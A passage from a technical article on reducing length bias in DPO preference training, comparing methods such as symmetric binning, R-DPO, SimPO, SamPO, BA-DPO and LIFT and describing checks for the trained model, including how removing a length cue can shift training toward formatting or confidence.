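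At least one version of their paper has a minus sign before the length term, which would give extra weight to pairs with longer chosen answers. Solving their equation for the reward gives a plus sign, and Yuan and colleagues report that they had to reverse the published sign. Anyone implementing R-DPO can check the sign by confirming that pairs with longer chosen answers get smaller weights.

SimPO averages over tokens, so a longer answer no longer gets a larger score just by having more terms in the sum. It also uses no reference model, which saves memory.

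SamPO, the modified loss from Lu and colleagues, counts the tokens in the shorter answer, draws the same number at random from the longer one, and sums the log-ratios of only those tokens. For answers of 300 and 100 tokens, both sums have 100 terms, so the drift the two answers share cancels on average. POET also matches the lengths, but it always keeps the opening of the longer answer instead of a random sample.

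### How balancing relates to a length term

Suppose 100 pairs each have one answer of 300 tokens and one of 100, and the longer answer wins 65 times. If nothing else distinguishes the answers, DPO pushes the margin of the longer answer over the shorter one towards the log-odds of the labels, log(65/35) = 0.62. Symmetric binning discards 30 of the 65 pairs that the longer answer won, which brings the log-odds to zero. Adding a length term to the loss keeps all 100 pairs, and the term supplies the 0.62, so the model doesn't need to learn a length preference to fit the labels.

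The same holds when the answers differ in content. Let p be the probability that the longer answer wins, given both texts. Let n<sup>+</sup> and n<sup>−</sup> be the numbers of pairs with this length gap that the longer and the shorter answer won. With enough data and training, the margin of the longer answer over the shorter one approaches

$$\Delta_{\text{balanced}}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{n^+}{n^-},\qquad \Delta_{\text{length term}}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-b$$

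where b is the amount that the length term adds when the longer answer wins. The two margins are equal if b = log(n<sup>+</sup>/n<sup>−</sup>). In principle, then, symmetric binning and a suitable length term train the model towards the same result. Both also remove any advantage that longer answers deserved.

The length term makes better use of the data than binning does. At the first step, the 65 pairs with longer winners have a weight of 0.35 each and the other 35 have a weight of 0.65 each, so both groups total 22.75 and the pull towards length cancels. After binning, each group has 35 pairs with a weight of 0.5 each, so each group totals 17.5.

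The disadvantage of R-DPO is that its length term has to be α times the gap. In the example, the 200-token gap needs an α of 0.62/200 = 0.0031. If the longer answer also wins 65% of pairs with a 20-token gap, those pairs need an α of 0.62/20 = 0.031. This problem seems realistic, because people in MultiPref favoured the longer answer about as often when it was slightly longer as when it was much longer. A single α will then correct too little at small gaps or too much at large ones. Symmetric binning avoids this because it treats each gap size separately. A developer could instead keep every pair and avoid α by calculating b for each bin from the audit and adding it to the loss, but this variant appears to be untested.

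A length term doesn't reliably remove the effect of the token sum either. A shared drift of m per token adds βm to the margin for every token of length gap, which is the same form as R-DPO's α term. With β = 0.1 and m = −0.02, an α of 0.002 would cancel this effect exactly, but α is fixed while the drift changes during training.

### Choosing α

In their own tests, Park and colleagues used an α of 0.01 for dialogue and 0.05 for summaries, which are about half as long. At a given β, the length term made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate.

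Raising β also shortens answers. R-DPO with a small β matched the average length of plain DPO with β = 0.5, but its win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. A length term therefore seems to be a better way to shorten answers than a larger β. Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried comparable changes in PPO, including a length penalty on the reward and a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model. Cai and colleagues describe such changes as sensitive to their settings and limited in effect.

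A value of α that works on one dataset can fail on another. On UltraFeedback, R-DPO with α = 0.05 shortened the answers of Phi-2, a small model, only from 276 to 269 tokens. *BA-DPO* reports that on MultiPref, an α of just 0.02 made answers collapse to 138 tokens. Any comparison with R-DPO therefore depends on how carefully the researchers chose α.

### R-DPO compared with LIFT

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama2-70B-Base with R-DPO on the original OpenAssistant pairs. The first two columns of results give the share of answers that exceed the AlpacaEval-LI limit, first with the limit in the prompt and then without it.

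| Training | Limit stated | No limit stated | Words, ordinary AlpacaEval | LC win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 60.7% | 211 | 13.1% | 7.45 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.01 | 63.8% | 57.9% | 204 | 11.3% | 6.65 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.1 | 45.0% | 48.6% | 187 | 13.6% | 6.53 |
| LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 65.7% | 220 | 15.4% | 7.54 |

With α = 0.1, R-DPO exceeded length limits less often than plain DPO, mainly because its responses were shorter in general. A fixed length penalty can't teach a model what the limit in a prompt means. Stating the limit lowered R-DPO's violation rate by less than four percentage points, compared with almost 59 for LIFT-DPO.

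R-DPO won 7.7% of all comparisons on AlpacaEval-LI, but about 14% of those where its answer met the length limit, close to LIFT-DPO's 15%. As with plain DPO, most of the gap between R-DPO and LIFT-DPO comes from answers that exceeded the limit and so lost automatically.

R-DPO did worse on MT-Bench, particularly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, where the score fell from 5.30 with plain DPO to 4.17 with the smaller α and 3.53 with the larger one. Shorter answers can't fully explain the drop, because the smaller α hardly shortened them. The larger α may also have effectively removed much of the training data. If the code counts length in tokens, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a weight of 0.007.

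The comparison fairly tests whether R-DPO can follow stated length limits, but it is a weaker test of how well R-DPO controls default length. Yuan and colleagues searched values of α from 0.01 to 0.1 but reported results for only the two ends of that range, on one model. A value in between might have preserved more quality. They also didn't train R-DPO on the pairs with length instructions, so the test doesn't show whether the two methods would work together.

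### R-DPO compared with Rc-DPO

Cai and colleagues tested R-DPO, like LIFT-plus and Rc-DPO, on ordinary AlpacaEval prompts. Each cell gives the result for plain DPO, then R-DPO.

| Model | Average words | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 517 → 583 | 33.5% → 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 436 → 466 | 46.3% → 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 261 → 235 | 28.4% → 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 248 → 216 | 42.5% → 42.6% |

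R-DPO lengthened the answers of both base models, the opposite of its purpose, and shortened those of both instruction-tuned models. The win rate rose clearly for the two Qwen models, less clearly for Llama-3.1-8B-Base, and not at all for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The judging did not correct for length, so the base models may have improved partly because their answers were longer.

Using the printed minus sign would explain why the base models wrote more, but not why the other two wrote less. α may also have been too small to matter. Cai and colleagues say they trained the compared methods with the settings recommended in the original papers, but R-DPO's settings depend on the dataset, and Park and colleagues didn't use OpenAssistant. Rc-DPO won more often than R-DPO on every model, by 5 to 22 points, but the R-DPO baseline was probably badly tuned, since it made the base models' answers longer.

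### Estimating the annotators' bias

BA-DPO, or bias-adjusted DPO, estimates the length preference during training, so the developer doesn't have to set α. The developer first defines what counts as a long answer. On MultiPref, an answer is long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+\theta\,(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)$$

where δ is 1 for a long answer and 0 otherwise, and θ is the estimated bias. If neither answer is long by this definition, the pair trains as it would under plain DPO. All annotators can share one θ, or each can have a separate deviation from a shared average. The two versions gave very similar models.

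The log-odds of the longer answer winning were 0.99 on the MultiPref pairs with a long answer, so balancing those pairs would amount to setting θ to 0.99. BA-DPO's estimate settled at about 0.8 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so it seems to have left part of the longer answers' advantage for the model to learn as quality. The labels alone can't show whether either estimate is the true bias, and both estimates reflect the choice to start training from the reference model.

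*BA-DPO* compares the method with R-DPO and SamPO. It measures answer length and how much better the implicit reward predicts held-out labels on pairs with a long answer than on pairs without one. A positive difference means the model still relies on a preference for length, and a negative difference means it has learned to prefer shorter answers.

| Training | Tokens, 0.5B model | Difference, 0.5B model | Tokens, 8B model | Difference, 8B model |
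|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.13 | 378 | 0.09 |
| BA-DPO, one shared θ | 341 | 0.02 | 344 | 0.03 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.04 | 317 | −0.04 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.09 | 383 | 0.06 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length and most of the reliance on it. R-DPO removed more of the length but reversed the preference for longer answers. The main results test R-DPO at only one α, so they don't show that BA-DPO is better than a well-tuned R-DPO. If the difference falls linearly as α rises from 0 to 0.005, it would reach zero at an α of about 0.004 for both models, with answers of roughly 330 tokens, close to BA-DPO's. BA-DPO's clearer advantage is that it achieves this without a search for the right α.

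It's unclear from the judge's scores which method produces better answers. For the larger model, the scores rise with answer length, from 4.9 before preference training to 6.7 for SamPO.

### Results for SamPO and SimPO

SamPO lengthened answers on MultiPref, but it shortened them in most of the tests by Lu and colleagues. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate and the average number of tokens after training on UltraFeedback.

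| Training | Tulu2-13B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10.0%, 262 | 22.9%, 421 |
| DPO | 15.0%, 372 | 23.2%, 422 |
| R-DPO | 13.4%, 250 | 27.4%, 377 |
| SimPO | 7.8%, 336 | 31.3%, 375 |
| SamPO | 17.6%, 339 | 32.0%, 375 |

SamPO removed less than a third of the length that DPO had added to Tulu2-13B's answers. This may be because much of the added length comes from the preference labels, and SamPO doesn't change which answer is preferred. The labels could also explain why SamPO failed to shorten answers on MultiPref, but not why it lengthened them. SamPO also produced longer summaries than DPO on TL;DR, the dataset that Park and colleagues also used, at 70 tokens compared with 54.

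SimPO was less stable. Tulu2-13B scored 29.6 on GSM8K when trained with SimPO, compared with 43.4 with plain DPO. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue data produced responses averaging 15 tokens with SimPO and 250 with DPO. Lu and colleagues used mostly the same settings for all methods, which is fair in one sense but can hurt a loss whose reward is on a different scale.

The choice of data can matter more than the choice between these losses. A public SimPO version of Llama3-8B-Instruct, trained on an augmented form of UltraFeedback, reached an LC win rate of 43.4%. The version that Lu and colleagues trained on the ordinary pairs reached 31.3%, only 0.7 points below SamPO. The training settings may also have differed, so the data may not account for the whole 12-point gap between the two SimPO versions.

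They also tested a version of DPO on Tulu2-13B that averages the log-ratio over each answer's tokens, then multiplies both averages by the mean length of the two answers. This also cancels the shared drift, and it cut the average answer to 283 tokens, with a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 14.5%. SamPO's random sampling scored higher but produced longer answers.

### Changing both the data and the loss

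The UltraFeedback-long and UltraFeedback-short experiment comes closest to testing data and loss together. Lu and colleagues also trained Tulu2-13B on each set with SamPO and averaged its scores over the same five accuracy benchmarks as the original DPO results.

| Training pairs | Average, DPO | Average, SamPO | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer always chosen | 51.0 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
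| Shorter answer always chosen | 40.6 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |

Changing only the loss to SamPO prevented most of the collapse on pairs where the shorter answer always won, so the direction of the labels can't explain the collapse by itself. But SamPO's average with these pairs is the same as before training, so the model made no measurable gain. SamPO also lowers the probability of fewer tokens in a long rejected answer, and this gentler update could have prevented the collapse even if the reward was no more accurate.

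Both subsets are completely one-sided. The formal argument suggests that balancing the data and adding a length term to the loss should give similar results when data are plentiful, but nobody seems to have tested this by training the same model on a length-balanced subset with plain DPO and on the full data with R-DPO, BA-DPO or SamPO. Nobody seems to have compared LIFT with SimPO, SamPO or BA-DPO on prompts with length limits either.

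### Training on the model's own answers

When a model generates new pairs during training, a length term can change the data instead of the loss. For example, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* applies a length penalty when choosing pairs.

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) compares corrections for a model trained over repeated rounds of DPO. A length penalty on the reward shortened answers by 1.2%, and R-DPO with α = 0.01 shortened them by 5.6%. R-DPO also raised the MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.80, while the AlpacaEval score hardly changed. The paper's own method, preference feature preservation, is meant to keep the preferences in the data from becoming more biased over the rounds, and it shortened answers more than either correction. These results suggest that a length term can be too weak when each round creates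 new biased pairs, though a larger α or penalty might have shortened answers more.

### Which approach to use

The right choice depends on what the audit finds and on whether users will state length limits.

| Problem | Method | Cost in data | What to tune | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favour longer answers | Symmetric binning | discards pairs, more if the imbalance is large | bin width | less than DPO |
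| Labels favour longer answers | R-DPO | none | α, for each dataset | about the same per run, but several trial runs |
| Labels favour longer answers | BA-DPO | none | definition of a long answer | about the same |
| Large gaps distort the token sum | Gap cap | discards pairs | cutoff | less than DPO |
| Large gaps distort the token sum | POET | cuts off the end of longer answers | nothing | less than DPO |
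| Large gaps distort the token sum | SamPO | none | nothing new | slightly more |
| Large gaps distort the token sum | SimPO | none | its own training settings | less, with no reference model |
| Model ignores stated limits | LIFT | adds up to two copies of each pair | share of original pairs, when to stop | up to three times as many pairs |

Symmetric binning is a sensible first choice for biased labels when there are plenty of pairs. It works with any DPO code, and the developer can check the balance before training but can see the effect of α only afterwards. If binning would discard too many pairs, R-DPO or BA-DPO is a better choice. BA-DPO suits a developer who can do only a few trial runs, and R-DPO one who wants to choose the final answer length.

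Methods that address different problems can be combined. For example, symmetric binning would correct the labels, and SamPO or POET would then address the token sum. Symmetric binning and R-DPO both correct the labels, so combining them would correct the labels twice. In the example with 100 pairs, binning brings the log-odds to zero, and R-DPO with an α of 0.0031 would then push them to −0.62, as if the shorter answer had won 65% of the time.

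A developer who adds LIFT's copies should probably apply a length term only to the original pairs. In the copies, length often decides which answer wins, and a length penalty would work against prompts that set a minimum word count.

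## Checking the trained model and finding new biases

An audit of the pairs shows whether the data are balanced, but not what the model learned from them. After training, a developer should compare the new model with the starting model and with a plain DPO model trained on the original pairs, using the same prompts and sampling settings for all three.

### The checks, in order

Answer length on unconstrained prompts is a good first check because measuring it takes little compute and needs no judge. The useful figures for each task are the median, the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the share of answers that hit the generation limit. Balancing has failed if the answers are still as long as plain DPO's, and it has overcorrected if they are much shorter than the starting model's. An overall average can hide both problems when they occur in different tasks. Many answers at the generation limit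 suggest that the model has trouble stopping.

The next test adds word limits to the same prompts, then repeats with each limit halved and quartered. Balanced pairs don't train a model to follow limits, so this test only checks that it hasn't got worse at following them. Yuan and colleagues plotted each answer's length divided by its limit, which is more informative than a violation rate. If the ratio climbs as limits tighten, the model isn't following them. If it stays near zero, the model is meeting the limits by writing almost nothing, which a few prompts with a minimum length will confirm.

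The next check compares the quality of answers of similar length. Each model generates several answers per prompt, and a judge compares the two closest in length, one from each model. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) accepts length ratios of up to 2 when it measures biases other than length. That limit is probably too loose here, because people in MultiPref already favoured the longer answer at a ratio of 1.25. A cap of 1.1 is safer. If plain DPO wins overall but only ties at similar length, its lead came from length. If the balanced model loses at similar length too, balancing has made its answers worse.

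The next step is to test factual knowledge and reasoning with both multiple-choice and free-form questions. In one typical failure, free-form accuracy drops while multiple-choice accuracy holds steady. In another, the model gives the correct final answer but leaves out the working.

The final check is to read samples from every task, including the shortest answers and those just under a stated length limit, and look for filler, gibberish, text that breaks off, and answers that offer help without giving any. If 2% of answers have such a defect, 50 random samples have a 64% chance of including one, and 150 have a 95% chance.

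### Why one score is not enough

The LC win rate still depends partly on length. Yuan and colleagues moved one LIFT-DPO model's score between about 23% and 29% by changing only the stated word limit. The largest difference in LC win rate between DPO and LIFT-DPO in the same paper was 2.8 points, less than half that range. A training method could therefore seem to improve or damage a model just by changing its usual answer length. Some of the change in score may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very tight limit forces the model to leave out useful content, but the score alone doesn't show how much.

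A violation rate doesn't measure content. In the EMNLP version of Yuan and colleagues' paper, the handwriting answer printed for the 80-word limit has a run of random letters, beginning "dslkfhhsadlf", just before the first tip. The paper lists the answer's length as 70 words, which is within the limit.

The letters are probably an editing slip and not the model's output. The 2024 preprint by Yuan and colleagues has the same answer without them, also listed at 70 words, and the clean text comes to 70 under the paper's counting rule. The random letters would add five "words", because the counting code doesn't check that words exist. The total would then be 75, which is still under the limit, so a length check would pass both versions.

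### How removing one cue can strengthen another

Preference labels can favour several features at once, such as length, formatting and a confident tone. Balancing by length removes only the length cue. For example, a hypothetical dataset might contain 1,000 pairs in which exactly one answer in each pair uses markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text.

| Chosen answer | Pairs | Chosen answer has markdown | Pairs after symmetric binning | Chosen answer has markdown |
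|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 600 | 360 | 400 | 240 |
| Shorter | 400 | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| All | 1,000 | 660 (66%) | 800 | 540 (67.5%) |

Shorter winners have markdown more often in this example, because a short answer usually needs some other advantage to win. Binning keeps every pair that the shorter answer won and discards a third of the pairs that the longer answer won. Always picking the longer answer is now right 50% of the time instead of 60%, while always picking the answer with markdown is right slightly more often. Markdown is now the easier shortcut, and the DPO loss still rewards any feature that widens the margin.

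Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for the general problem that correcting one bias can redirect training towards features correlated with it. Developers usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers, but the trained model then writes new answers, in which the features may be correlated differently.

In a simple version of their argument, a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and true quality, each in standard deviations, and a correction removes length. Training with the corrected reward instead of the original changes the model's average confidence and quality by

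$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_{lc}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_{lq}}{\beta}$$

Here ρ<sub>lc</sub> is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's answers, and ρ<sub>lq</sub> is the correlation between length and quality. If longer answers hedge more, ρ<sub>lc</sub> is negative and removing length makes the model more confident. If longer answers are also better, quality falls.

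Scores on a fixed test set don't depend on either correlation. Lamparth and colleagues use this to construct four reference models with identical scores on any such test set. The correction succeeds with the first model. It improves quality but shifts another bias with the second, lowers quality and shifts another bias with the third, and only lowers quality with the fourth. To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to measure quality and the other features in the answers the model writes before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough of these measurements reported to establish success. However, their definition of a bias shift is broad, since it includes any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease.

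### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward and trained four models at each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
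| MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA (free-form facts) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have accepted the strong penalty. With that penalty, stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Models trained without the penalty stayed close to the starting model on all these measures, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the damage.

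The evidence that training shifted from length to confidence is weaker. Confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the 95% interval for accuracy under the strong penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model's reward came to depend more on confidence, or whether the model refused more questions.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

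Their best-of-N experiment tested two published length corrections on five reward models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K problems. They then selected the answer that each reward model scored highest, with and without a correction.

One of the corrections, post-hoc calibration, fits a curve that predicts reward from length and subtracts that prediction from the scores. Across all AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K.

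The table shows how calibration affected each reward model. An LC win rate below 50% means that the model picked worse answers after calibration than before.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | LC win rate after calibration | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
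| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

The two correlations can differ because the pooled one also reflects differences between prompts. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, a curve fitted to all the answers will subtract too much for length when comparing answers to the same prompt. That would explain why three reward models went from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher.

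The other correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. It weakened the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval for all five reward models. Four of them then picked better answers, with LC win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's win rate fell to 46.2%.

Most of these changes are small. This experiment shows that a correction can pass a length test and still fail in use, but it doesn't show that another bias replaced length, because it didn't measure other features.

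### What carries over to DPO

Lamparth and colleagues used separate reward models in both experiments and ran no DPO training. But they prove that comparing a model's answers before and after a correction identifies the correction's outcome for DPO too, including when the correction changes the preference pairs. Their proof that fixed test sets are insufficient covers only corrections applied directly to a trained model's implicit reward, though they expect the same to hold for changes to the data or the loss.

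There is some evidence that adding a length penalty to DPO can make the trained model worse. In the R-DPO experiments on summaries, Park and colleagues added a penalty at β = 0.05, and the win rate fell from about 56% to 44–45%. They described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant. Each result comes from a single run, and the GPT-4 judge may have favoured longer summaries.

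*BA-DPO* comes closest to showing substitution in DPO. The MultiPref labels favour markdown almost exactly as much as length, yet plain DPO lengthened answers and hardly changed the use of markdown. R-DPO with α = 0.02, the setting that made answers collapse to 138 tokens, raised the markdown rate to 0.70, above plain DPO's. With the much smaller α of 0.005, the implicit reward slightly disfavoured markdown. Substitution may therefore depend on how strong the length penalty is. R-DPO changes the loss, and there seems to be no comparable test of length-balanced pairs.

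### Style differences in pairs with almost no length gap

The pairs that Curci and colleagues generated with two OLMo2 models partly substitute for such a test, since neither answer is consistently longer. They also averaged the loss over tokens, which further limited the effect of length. The table shows how many percentage points the average benchmark score changed after DPO for OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original data were designed for, and for four models from other families.

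| Source of the pairs | Longer answer chosen | Average change, four models | Change, OLMo2-1B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, ranked by a judge | 55.3% | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| OLMo2-32B over OLMo2-1B | 43.8% | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 47.7% | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.5% | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 81.7% | 0.0 | +0.5 |

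On the four other models, one of the OLMo2 sets did best among the five sets built from two generators, so a small length gap may have helped. Its gain was still well under half that of the original mix, and both OLMo2 sets made OLMo2-1B-SFT slightly worse.

To look for other cues, Curci and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems. It used only 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed results, and no information about length. It ranked a random chosen OLMo2 answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time. On pairs from two other generators, the figure was 100%.

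The DPO runs show that removing the length gap doesn't guarantee good preference data. Formatting may have caused the poor results, but Curci and colleagues didn't test this by removing the formatting differences and retraining. The classifier results also cover only mathematics, where models differ sharply in how they format answers.

An indirect test supports their explanation. Drawing the answers from nine models instead of two should make formatting a less reliable cue. This change raised the average gain for three of the four other models, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B, but not for Mistral-7B. It also changed the difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers, so formatting may not fully explain the larger gains.

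A developer can run the same kind of classifier on length-balanced pairs before training, separately for each task. After training, the developer should count the same features in the model's answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses simple measures for this, such as a yes-or-no flag for list formatting. Agreement with a user's mistaken claims and stated confidence are harder to measure, but the GRPO experiment is a good reason to include at least confidence.

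### An example acceptance table

Suppose a developer balances a mixed dataset by symmetric binning and trains an eight-billion-parameter model on it. All the numbers below are invented. The developer sets the conditions before training, so that they can't use a good result on one measure to excuse a bad result on another.

| Check | Starting model | Plain DPO | Balanced DPO | Condition for balanced DPO | Result |
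|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median words, chat | 210 | 290 | 225 | within 15% of starting model | pass |
| Median words, mathematics | 180 | 205 | 120 | within 15% of starting model | fail |
| Violation rate, full limit | 12% | 15% | 11% | no higher than plain DPO | pass |
| Violation rate, half the limit | 38% | 47% | 41% | no higher than plain DPO | pass |
| LC win rate | 22% | 26% | 28% | no lower than plain DPO | pass |
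| Wins against plain DPO at similar length (600 prompts) | | | 51% | at least 48% | pass |
| Free-form factual accuracy (1,000 questions) | 56% | 55% | 54% | at most 3 points below plain DPO | pass |
| Mathematics accuracy (1,000 problems) | 62% | 63% | 57% | at most 3 points below plain DPO | fail |
| Answers with markdown | 41% | 44% | 63% | within 10 points of starting model | fail |
| Defects in 150 samples | 1 | 2 | 2 | at most 3 | pass |

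The developer should reject this model, even though it has the best LC win rate and its chat answers are close to their original length. Its mathematics answers are a third shorter than the starting model's, and its mathematics accuracy is six points below plain DPO's. The standard error of that gap is about 2.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Reading the mathematics samples would show whether the model has stopped writing out its working.

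The likely cause is that binning discarded many mathematics pairs in which the longer answer won because it showed more steps. In the next run, the developer could keep all the original mathematics pairs and balance only the chat pairs, much as *Olmo 3* limited its length cap to chat. The rise in markdown suggests that formatting has partly replaced length as a cue. To correct this, the developer could balance the chat pairs by both markdown and length, then rerun every check.
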